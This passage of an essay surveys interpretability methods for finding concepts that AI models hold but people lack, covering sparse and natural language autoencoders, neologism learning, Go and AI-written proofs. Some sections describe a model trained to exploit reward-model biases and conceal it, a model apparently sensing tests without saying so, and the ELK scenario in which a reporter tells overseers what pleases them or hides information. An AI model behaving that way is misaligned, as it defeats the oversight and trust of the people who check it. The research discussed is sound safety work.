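Attribution can already help rule out concepts that only seem to matter. Hu and colleagues traced why a model was about to write "Wait" after correctly finding that two numbers add up to 70. The word came largely from features that promote words of hesitation, rather than from doubt about the answer. Those features depended in turn on features for the formatting of the prompt, and the 70 made no meaningful contribution. The tracing followed only the changes from fine-tuning, so the base model's computation might still have included some checking.

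*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested features that were more active in step-by-step reasoning than in direct answers. The researchers inserted words such as "Wait" and "But" into text that contained no reasoning, to see whether the words alone activated the features. For the features that passed, a language model looked for counterexamples. None of the features met the paper's criteria for genuine reasoning. Any candidate from the other contrasts should have to pass a similar test, although a feature that responds to a word could still have a useful role elsewhere.

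Applying attribution to many verified solutions could identify features that repeatedly help a model solve problems, including features that nobody can name. This also has not been tried as a way to find concepts unknown to humans.

### Teaching a student

Schut and colleagues used a student network to filter their candidates, and its improvement could serve as a relevance signal for language models too. Researchers would choose problems where a feature is active, train a weaker model on the stronger model's solutions, and test it on new problems of the same kind. They would need to subtract the benefit of ordinary practice:

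relevance = (gain from the feature's examples) − (gain from other examples of similar difficulty, length and style)

If the student's score rises from 20 to 35 per cent with the feature's examples and from 20 to 31 per cent with the others, the gain attributable to the feature is 4 percentage points. If the two results are independent, that difference would reach two standard errors with about 1,100 test problems in each condition. Very few of AlphaZero's candidates passed the student test, so a full search could require training a great many students.

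The student might also learn something other than the concept. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) mentions experiments in which sequences that looked meaningless to people passed concepts between models of the same family. A student from a different family would therefore be a better test. The paper cites the AlphaZero work and suggests turning such hidden concepts into new words in future research. No published study appears to have used a student's improvement to search a language model for concepts that people lack.

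### New compared with what?

None of these signals shows that a concept is new. To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games, which AlphaZero had never seen. A language model has learned from most of the human work that researchers could use for comparison, so they can't treat the model's knowledge as independent of human knowledge.

Researchers could still collect expert solutions to the problems that the model solves, run both sets of solutions through the model, and calculate the same novelty score. But solutions, unlike chess positions, have a writing style, which can affect the score. Suppose the first of three numbers tracks a known idea and the second tracks chatty prose. If human solutions vary only along the first and the model's vary along both, a candidate of (0.6, 0.8, 0) has an error of 0.8 for the human solutions and 0 for the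 model's. It looks new only because the experts don't write in a chatty style. Rewriting their solutions in the model's style would add the second direction to the human sample and reduce the score to zero.

A harder problem is that human text can activate a concept that no human has. The tide clerk's log would activate a model's representation of the tides even if the clerk had never heard of them. A filter that rejects everything active on human text would therefore reject any new concepts that a model might learn from such text. A better test would be whether people act on the concept. For example, if the concept marks when a certain method works, researchers could check whether experts choose that method more often at those times. Experts' choices are better evidence than their explanations because they might have the concept but be unable to describe it.

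The base model is a poor stand-in for human knowledge. A crosscoder can pick out what reinforcement learning added to it, but counting only those additions as unknown to humans would wrongly exclude any unknown concept from pre-training. It would also include familiar human skills that the base model had failed to learn.

Researchers can create the cleanest baseline by removing a known concept from the training data. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether language models about the size of GPT-2 could discover zero in simple arithmetic. The models could not discover it on their own, with or without earlier training on language. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples that used zero, and earlier language training roughly halved the number they needed.

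That experiment tested discovery, but a similar one could test the search methods. Researchers could withhold a concept from a model's training text, let the model learn it from an automatic check, and see whether any of these relevance signals picks it out. This is also untried. If the methods missed a concept researchers knew was there, their failure to find an unknown one in Claude or GPT would be very weak evidence that none exists.

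## Can interpretability tools find a concept that has no name?

Once researchers know that a direction in a model's activations helps it answer correctly, they still have to find out what the direction represents. They usually do this by splitting the activations into many features and asking a language model to describe each one. This works well for concepts that have names, such as rabbits or the Byzantine Empire, but the language model has no word for a concept unknown to humans.

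### Rebuilding activations from a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation, x, into a long list of strengths, z, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by a direction from its dictionary and adds up the results to get a copy of the activation, x̂. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a common form of the loss:

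loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term is the error in the copy, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the strengths, and λ sets how heavily training penalises that sum. Suppose λ is 1, the activation is (3, 4), and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A strength of 3 on (1, 0) and 4 on (0, 1) rebuilds the activation exactly, with a loss of 7. A strength of 5 on (0.6, 0.8) also rebuilds it exactly, but with a loss of 5. Training therefore favours a dictionary that can rebuild each activation from a few directions. Some autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the K largest strengths.

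An autoencoder's loss does not refer to human concepts. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a dictionary of unreadable directions would satisfy the loss as well as a readable one. This is an advantage in a search for unknown concepts because an autoencoder, unlike a probe, could in principle pick out a concept that nobody has thought of.

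### Labels in human words

Researchers label a feature after finding it. In automated interpretability, they show a language model some texts in which the feature is strong and others in which it is weak, and ask what the first group has in common. Its answer becomes the label. Another model then uses only this label to mark which texts contain the concept, and the label's score measures how well these marks agree with the feature's actual strengths. In one example that Peng and colleagues reproduce, a feature labelled "Byzantine Empire" responds to mentions of the empire in English, French and Spanish. Another, from speeches in the US Congress, is labelled "A person named Katie or Kathryn".

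Suppose nobody had a concept of tides, and a feature tracked high water in harbour diaries. If all the sample entries came from days when high water was at about seven in the evening, the labeller might write "evening" and get an excellent score. High water comes about 50 minutes later each day, so the label would fail on entries from the following week. With more varied entries, the labeller might write "harbour activity". A model using that label might mark 90 per cent of the high-water entries but also 60 per cent of the others, for an average accuracy of 65 per cent across the two groups. A label for a feature that responded to an arbitrary mixture of texts could easily get the same score.

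The labeller can therefore give an unfamiliar concept a familiar label, a vague label or a low score, and none of these results distinguishes it from an ordinary concept or from junk. According to Šekrst and Geld, the OpenAI researchers who first automated the procedure, for neurons in GPT-2, acknowledged part of this problem when they said that the score can't show whether a label captures what a neuron does or something correlated with it.

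*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) criticises Anthropic for treating its feature labels as only hypotheses while relying on the assumption that features match human concepts. Researchers who assume this have little reason to check whether a feature with a plausible label represents something else.

### What the tools leave unexplained

Attempts to label the components of language models have often failed. In OpenAI's 2023 study, only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL got a label that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so no short label would fit it even if each of those things were familiar. Peng and colleagues note that language models can describe the features of sparse autoencoders much more accurately than they can describe neurons. Many of the low scores therefore probably came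 from studying neurons instead of features.

Autoencoders also fail to rebuild part of each activation. The ones that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 left up to 35 per cent of the variance unexplained. The missing part could contain unknown concepts, but it could also contain familiar ones that are too rare for the autoencoder to learn. If leaving out a concept of strength 3 adds 9 to the squared error whenever it occurs, and it occurs once in 10,000 tokens, the average increase is only 0.0009. Leaving out a concept of strength 1 that occurs once in 100 tokens would add 0.01 on average, about 11 times as much, so training will include that one first. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised autoencoders to find rare concepts.

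There is some evidence that autoencoders lose information about familiar concepts. Peng and colleagues describe 113 tasks in which researchers used classifiers to detect known concepts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Across these tasks, classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the original activations. In another study, with 500 concepts, simpler methods did better than the autoencoder. Peng and colleagues' explanation is that the activation an autoencoder rebuilds contains less information than the original.

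The best reason to keep looking is that an unfamiliar concept would be expected to get a low score. The small networks that multiplied by adding logarithms also looked disorderly until researchers applied the right mathematics. An unlabelled feature deserves attention if it reappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder and removing it makes correct answers less likely. The studies that Costa and Tolooshams cite suggest that many features won't reappear. The share of features without a good label is therefore a poor estimate of how much a model knows that people don't.

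### Directions that match no idea

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that a direction can stand out statistically in a model's activations without matching any idea a person would recognise as coherent. They cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random baselines did as well as fully trained autoencoders on tests of detecting and editing concepts. Passing such tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the units in which a model computes.

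They also warn that a language model can write a fluent label for a group of documents with nothing in common. A person may then call the label reasonable without asking whether they would have thought of it themselves. A better test is to have people label the group without seeing the model's label, then compare the two. If the labels match, the group probably has a familiar theme. If they differ, the group could be incoherent or could reflect a concept that neither people nor the model can express.

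Madsen and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the concepts before training. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts that people should recognise, and trained a model called Steerling-8B to pass its predictions through them. The score for each possible output token is then a sum:

score = (contributions of the concepts) + (residual)

The residual is what the model adds to its prediction without using any of the listed concepts. Larger models relied more on the concepts and less on the residual. The training objective encouraged the use of human concepts, so this doesn't show that ordinary models become more human-like as they grow.

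Even a concept chosen in advance can include information that its name leaves out. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. An unfamiliar concept could be hidden in the same way, under a correct but incomplete label. Their definition of a concept requires that people can recognise it, so an unfamiliar concept could not appear in the library.

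### Using autoencoders to discover unknowns

Peng and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders are often worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want. They propose using them to discover unknown concepts instead. Their main example is HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva and colleagues that looks for the features of a text that predict some outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. It has three steps:

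1. Train a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the texts.
2. Select the features that best predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model describe each selected feature, and treat the description as a hypothesis, such as "headlines about this subject get more clicks".

The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and raters found them more helpful. Researchers have found some surprising patterns with similar methods. In data that companies use to train models on human preferences, toxic responses often won, and responses that emphasised environmental sustainability tended to lose. In another comparison, a larger OLMo 2 model was better than a smaller one at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Grok-4 asks users for context more often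 than GPT-5 does.

These discoveries are about which concepts matter, and people already had all of those concepts. Peng and colleagues say so in a footnote, explaining that they use "unknown" to mean only that the researcher could not have named the relevant concept beforehand. A psychologist may understand surprise without knowing that it predicts clicks. Such a result is a new connection on the scale of novelty used for the AI proofs.

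The last step of HypotheSAEs also tends to remove anything unfamiliar. Once a feature has a description, researchers can mark texts by it and test the hypothesis without the autoencoder. Peng and colleagues count this as a strength because it catches unreliable features. But if the description leaves out an unfamiliar part of the feature, the test does too. Researchers could look for such losses by comparing how well the feature and its description predict the outcome on new texts. Suppose the feature explains 12 per cent of the variation in clicks, and marking the texts by its description explains only 5 per cent. The 7-point difference could come from careless marking or from a useful distinction that the description doesn't express. If several labellers and human readers all failed to close the gap, the feature would be a good candidate for closer study.

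Any such search needs strict statistical tests, because with 5,000 features and the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 250 would appear to predict the outcome by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines the search for hypotheses with formal tests designed for large numbers of them. A feature may also predict clicks only because it tracks something else, such as the section of the newspaper. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) accounts for such factors when it selects features.

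### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed giving machine concepts new words, and *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* tests the idea. The researchers added one new word, or neologism, to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. Each training example was an ordinary question plus "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, followed by a response that showed the concept. For one word, every response was a single sentence.

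The simplest loss is the negative log-probability of the example response. A version that worked better rewarded changes to the embedding that made the example more likely than the model's usual response, and more likely than it had been before training.

The researchers trained new words for seven simple concepts, using 2,100 examples each, and tested them on 100 new questions. On average, the words moved the model 92 per cent of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the examples.

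They then asked the model what each word meant. To check an answer, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word, which they call plug-in evaluation. They used both single synonyms and longer descriptions that another model had compiled from the answers to 12 questions. The table shows how much of the distance each covered:

| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
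| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to four. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because models respond to them similarly, though people see little connection between them.

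This is a real difference in how models respond to words, but the concept behind it is just brevity. Some of the other odd synonyms may reflect the word that training started from as much as the concept. The researchers started the word for wrong answers from the embedding of "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". The word for flattery started from the same embedding, and its synonyms included "unique" and "uncommon".

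The results for "like" show why a failed description is weak evidence of a concept with no name. Anyone could describe this concept as "use the word 'like' a lot", yet the model's own description covered only 32 per cent of the distance.

Another experiment comes closer to an unfamiliar concept. The researchers trained a new word for responses to which a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than it did to a reference response. People can state this rule, but they can't easily tell which responses satisfy it. Gemma produced such responses 67 per cent of the time with the new word, and 28 per cent of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. A word can therefore stand for a pattern that is hard to describe by the text's content.

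Neologism learning still needs examples of the concept, so it can't find an unknown concept by itself. Researchers could collect responses in which an unexplained feature is strong and train a new word on them. They could then use the word to ask the model for more examples, or for the same concept in another subject, even if nobody could define the concept. But if the model defined the word, it would again use existing words.

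### Turning activations into text and back

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, use text in place of a dictionary of directions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the squared difference between the two:

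loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. Their autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

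This loss doesn't require readable text either. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, and later penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. These measures keep the text readable, but they also push the verbalizer to describe any unfamiliar concept in Claude's usual phrases.

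The descriptions can still reveal things that other tools miss. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It also taught the model to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause of this behavior without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

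In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's activations bring out knowledge that the model doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text. However, all three attributes have ordinary names, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone.

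A description can also give a familiar name to a different concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. As one would expect, references to testing became less common when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state tracking how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. The experiments show that the model distinguishes the more realistic prompts from the originals, but "belief that it is being tested" may not be the right name for that distinction.

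### Are the words enough?

Šekrst and Geld argue that even if a reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description, the description may not express everything in the activation. It may only identify the activation, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, provides evidence for this. The researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, the first starting from Claude's normal descriptions of texts and the second from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. The first explained 70 per cent of the variance and the second 68 per cent, but when Claude Opus 4.8 checked the claims in the second one's descriptions against the original texts, it judged 99.3 per cent of them implausible. Even for the first autoencoder, the share of plausible claims fell from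 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning, while the reconstruction improved.

Part of the explanation is that even the false descriptions nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the paragraph about the last token explained 67 per cent of the variance. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to use. The study used a small, fairly old model, and Anthropic's descriptions are more accurate. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were right, but only 24 per cent of claims about specific details were.

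Anthropic checked the descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French. Each change made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the text rather than its exact wording.

This still wouldn't show that a person could learn the concept from the text, because the reconstructor is a copy of the model and starts with the model's concepts. In the world without a concept of tides, a description might mention a harbour, wet steps and boats leaving at seven. A reconstructor that already represented the tides could infer high water from these clues and rebuild the activation almost perfectly, while a person could read the same words without learning anything about tides. To show that the text teaches people the concept, researchers would have to test readers on new cases.

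Failed reconstruction is equally ambiguous. The missing 20 to 40 per cent of the variance could include something that words can't express, or familiar details that didn't fit into the description. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became less informative about mathematical methods and historical periods late in training, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that details that help more with reconstruction may replace those that help less. An unfamiliar concept with a small effect on the activation could be left out of the description for the same reason.

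### What larger tools would and would not deliver

Larger sparse autoencoders have room for rarer concepts, and better language models should write more precise labels. Some concepts that seem to have no name would then turn out to have an obscure one, perhaps from a branch of law or a trade manual. The remaining features would be more interesting, but there could still be many of them. Anthropic's readable network for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. If labelling failed for only 1 per cent of them, researchers would have 300,000 to examine and would need a relevance signal to choose among them.

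Natural language autoencoders take too much compute to run on every token of a long text. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens before describing them. This helped to detect invented facts, which affected the activations over a whole passage, but it hid a secret word that was mainly detectable at one point. Averaging could also hide a concept that matters only at the turning point of a proof. Comparing models can take less compute, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained for one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss.

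Bazzani and Mossing also made descriptions more accurate by rewarding claims that a language model could confirm from the text. This should help with familiar subjects, but no judge can confirm a claim about a concept it lacks, and greater scale would not solve that.

Larger tools should therefore find many more new connections, as HypotheSAEs has begun to do, and produce a better list of features that nobody can explain. They won't show which of those features are new concepts, because a better labeller still writes in existing words. Withholding a known concept from training, as suggested for testing relevance signals, would also show how often these tools miss a concept. If that concept were zero, for example, the labeller would also have to be trained without it, or it would recognise zero and label it as usual.

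## Could people learn such a concept, and what if they could not?

The main reason to look for concepts that only a model has is to teach them to people, who benefit from a concept only when they can use it. Teaching is also the best test of whether researchers have found such a concept, because a person who starts without it and then recognises it in new cases must have learned it from the lesson. Failure is harder to interpret, since the lesson may have been bad, the concept may be too difficult, or there may have been no concept to teach.

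### A model as teacher

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Been Kim and colleagues propose that the model do the teaching. In agentic interpretability, the model holds a long conversation with the learner, keeps track of what the learner knows, and chooses what to explain next. Most other interpretability tools examine a model without involving it in the explanation.

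In their hypothetical chess example, a language-model version of AlphaZero detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional plans. It gives an unfamiliar concept a temporary name, shows examples, and sets quizzes to find the gaps in the player's understanding. Its puzzles are slightly too hard for the player to solve alone. This difficulty is based on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's argument that people learn most from tasks they can manage only with guidance.

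The final test uses new positions. If x is a position and y is the model's output, a function f gives the true value of the concept:

c = f(x, y)

The learner sees each position and guesses whether the concept is present, and the score is the share of correct guesses. Suppose the concept is present on half of 40 new boards. A player guessing at random would get 20 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so a player who gets 30 right has almost certainly learned something, but it might only be a surface cue. If "the king looks exposed" matches the concept on three boards in four, a player who knows just that cue will also get about 30 right. The test therefore needs many boards on which the cue and the concept disagree.

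A high score also shows only that the learner can predict the model, and the concept might still be useless. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring the learner's performance, such as a player's Elo rating, when nobody can calculate the concept's true value. It would be safer to measure both prediction and performance whenever possible.

A model could also teach a familiar concept in place of the one it uses, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had added the numbers another way. Choosing the examples based on the model's activations, rather than on its own account, would reduce this risk. Kim and colleagues also suggest using language models in place of human learners during development, because experiments with people are slow and expensive. But a language model may already have the concept that people lack, so its success would be weak evidence that people could learn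 it.

The proposal reports no trial with people. The closest experiment is the AlphaZero study, in which four grandmasters saw fixed examples without any conversation. There is much more data on Go players, although nobody planned their experience as a lesson.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used the first 60 moves of each game and had KataGo, a superhuman program, judge every move:

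quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

If KataGo's choice gives a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 49, the quality is 97. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game. The sooner this move came, the more novel they considered the game.

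Quality had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. It then rose sharply, and players began to leave known sequences earlier. The table gives average quality relative to familiar moves before 2016, after adjusting for the player and the move number:

| Kind of move | Before superhuman programs | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar or later moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First novel move in a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

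Each player makes 30 of the 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points per move would add up to about 18 points against an opponent who had not improved.

Novel moves improved most, but they were slightly worse than other moves on average. Each game also has only one first novel move, so the extra improvement in these moves adds less than 0.01 points to the average move. The evidence for the title's suggestion that novelty improved play is therefore weaker than the evidence that play improved. Novel moves could have helped by leading to better positions later, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

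### Understanding or memorising?

Players could have improved by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40 per cent or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99 per cent of games have left every known sequence, yet quality rose here too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's choices, where a memorised sequence would no longer apply. These replies also improved.
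- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the record, dated just before 2016, so that copied sequences would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These results make it unlikely that players only memorised whole openings, but they may still have memorised smaller pieces. Go players learn standard sequences for the corners, and the same sequence can fit thousands of boards that differ elsewhere. A player could also have copied a move from a program other than KataGo, and the first test would have counted it as the player's own.

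The timing is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement, since nothing similar had happened in the previous 66 years. But there was no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs. The improvement probably came from both memorised patterns and better judgement, and the study doesn't identify any concept that players acquired. Researchers could look for one by using the prediction test on boards where the standard corner sequences don't apply.

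The result is still encouraging for teaching. For almost any move a player considers, a Go program can suggest a better one and estimate the chance of winning. Professionals seem to have learned from this feedback, even though the programs explained nothing in words.

### Digesting proofs

Mathematicians are now trying to learn from machines on a larger scale. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) argues that mathematicians should give less credit for being the first to find a proof and more for making it understandable.

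In the past, someone who solved a hard problem usually also produced new techniques, which students then learned and textbooks included. The number of solved problems was therefore a reasonable measure of progress. AI systems can produce solutions without producing new techniques for people to learn, and companies have a financial incentive to use them this way. Tao cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

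Tao divides the work into five stages:

1. Find a proof.
2. Verify it.
3. Explain it clearly.
4. Have other mathematicians digest and accept it.
5. Work it into the standard theory of the field.

AI speeds up the first two stages most, so proofs pile up waiting for the later ones. By August 2026, the database of Erdős problems had dozens of AI submissions, many of which no expert had volunteered to vouch for. Tao considers the most valuable stage to be the last, in which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". This is also when an idea from one proof is most likely to become a reusable concept.

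AI-written proofs tend to be hard to learn from. According to Tao, they often explain trivial steps at length and hurry through the most original ones, where a new concept would be. Very smooth writing can also hide which steps are difficult. When human authors struggle with a step, they often leave signs of it, such as an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) also reports that AI proofs tend to rebuild results from foundations instead of citing known shortcuts. Readers who expect this may find the proofs less confusing.

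Tao proposes that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Under this rule, a proof that no human can explain would be incomplete even if a computer had verified it. This is a modest version of the teaching test, and a speaker could pass it by reciting steps they can't use elsewhere. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard set a higher standard in an interview with Fortune (2026), saying that you understand something when you "make it fit in your brain" and can regenerate the result from the idea.

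AI may also help clear the backlog. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists several guides to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that people made within days, mostly with AI help. They include a 73-page account that marks which steps are taken on trust, and an interactive map linked to the Lean code. Such guides make the proof easier to read, but the best evidence that they teach its ideas would be readers applying those ideas to a different problem.

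### Is an unread proof a proof?

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof in the full sense must be intelligible and shareable. Mathematicians can in principle check such a proof themselves, so they don't have to take anyone's word that the theorem is true. For most of history, proving a new theorem also required understanding the ideas that make it true. Millions of lines of code that nobody can follow don't provide that understanding.

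In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that a proof can be valuable without being formally correct, since some failed proofs introduced exceptionally useful ideas, and that formal correctness alone does not make a proof valuable. They cite a thought experiment by the philosopher Yehuda Rav about an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought such an oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent methods and concepts while searching for proofs.

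The main reply is that a result counts as knowledge once it has been checked, even if nobody understands it yet. Weatherall and Wolfson quote the philosopher and mathematician Jeremy Avigad, who argues that a formal derivation is enough to justify a claim. Mathematicians have accepted results on weaker grounds than this. Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* gives the example of Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of Kepler's conjecture. After four years, its 12 referees were 99 per cent certain that it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005.

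The check on the Riemann proof was stricter. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after its release. Others can rerun the check, so they don't have to take Anthropic's word for the result, though they do have to trust the checking software.

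A proof that people can read can still be wrong. McBurnett describes a rival, human-written proof of the hypothesis, a 940-page work by Alessandro Masullo. About 90 people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 false statements, and showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

The reply is convincing about facts. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop the condition without understanding why it holds. But learning a fact is different from learning a concept, and someone who relies on the Lean check learns that the hypothesis is true without learning any of the ideas that could help with another problem. A few days after the announcement, Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A written proof of roughly 700 pages now exists, so in this case understanding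 seems to be delayed rather than impossible.

### When nobody can check the translation

Go games have winners and Lean can check proofs, but many questions have no such test. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes the problem this creates for people who oversee AI systems. In its hypothetical example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery. For each possible series of actions, the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions that lead to the video they rate best.

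Some actions could let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To predict that video correctly, the model would probably have to represent the theft. This is latent knowledge, which the model has but does not report.

Developers could train an extra part of the model, called a reporter, to answer questions using the model's activations. People would provide the correct answers in simple situations that they fully understood. But two very different reporters could learn to give those answers. A direct translator converts what the model represents into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

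| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only cases like the first two, where both reporters give the same answers, so training does not favour the honest reporter. If people mislabel some cases, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

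Unknown concepts make this harder. If the thief's method used only familiar ideas, an overseer could ask for an explanation and look for the trick in it. But if the method used a fact about transistors that no physicist knew, the overseer could not recognise the trick in the plan or tell whether a reassuring answer was honest or merely pleasing.

### Could overseers learn the missing concepts?

One proposal is to have AI assistants teach people what the model knows. Christiano and colleagues grant that the assistants might be honest, but object that gradient descent, the usual algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, may find useful knowledge with much less computation than any process that explains each step to people. For example, training a model to explain why a protein folds could take much more computation than training one just to predict its shape. Even if people could learn all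 of a model's concepts, they might not have time to do so before someone used the model.

People could instead adopt whatever picture of the world predicts best, even if they would never have found it themselves. But this picture might contain nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "thief". They could then predict the video without knowing how to answer the question they care about.

Other replies change how the reporter learns. One is to penalise complicated reporters by minimising

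errors on the training questions + λ × length of the reporter's program

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason, while a translator may only need to find where the main model represents the diamond. If the simulator takes 1,000 lines and the translator 200, the penalty selects the translator. But if the main model represents the vault atom by atom, translating "diamond" might take 5,000 lines, and the penalty would select the simulator.

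Many other proposals follow the same pattern. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a competition that received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Many entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI, since true information should be more useful than human guesses. However, the reporter could hide useful information in the phrasing of false answers. Others suggested penalising answers that change suddenly when the situation changes slightly. This could catch a simulator that stops reporting a theft once the thief becomes too quick for the camera. But a small change in activations can represent a large change in the world, much as adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning.

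The centre rejects a method if it can describe one plausible case in which the method fails. This is a sensible standard for systems that might become much more capable than their overseers, but rejecting a method this way doesn't show that it would fail on actual models. Some rejected methods may work well on a model whose concepts are close to human ones.

Kim and colleagues suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its activations, so that a deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with changes it didn't make. They concede that agentic interpretability may be the wrong tool for such a model, because the method relies on the model's cooperation.

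### How much depends on unknown concepts?

If a model's concepts are mostly human ones, eliciting its knowledge should be much easier. Researchers could look for a direction that represents the diamond, and a penalty on complexity would tend to favour honest translation. But even a model with only familiar concepts could learn to give the answers that people like, since the labels alone would not prevent this.

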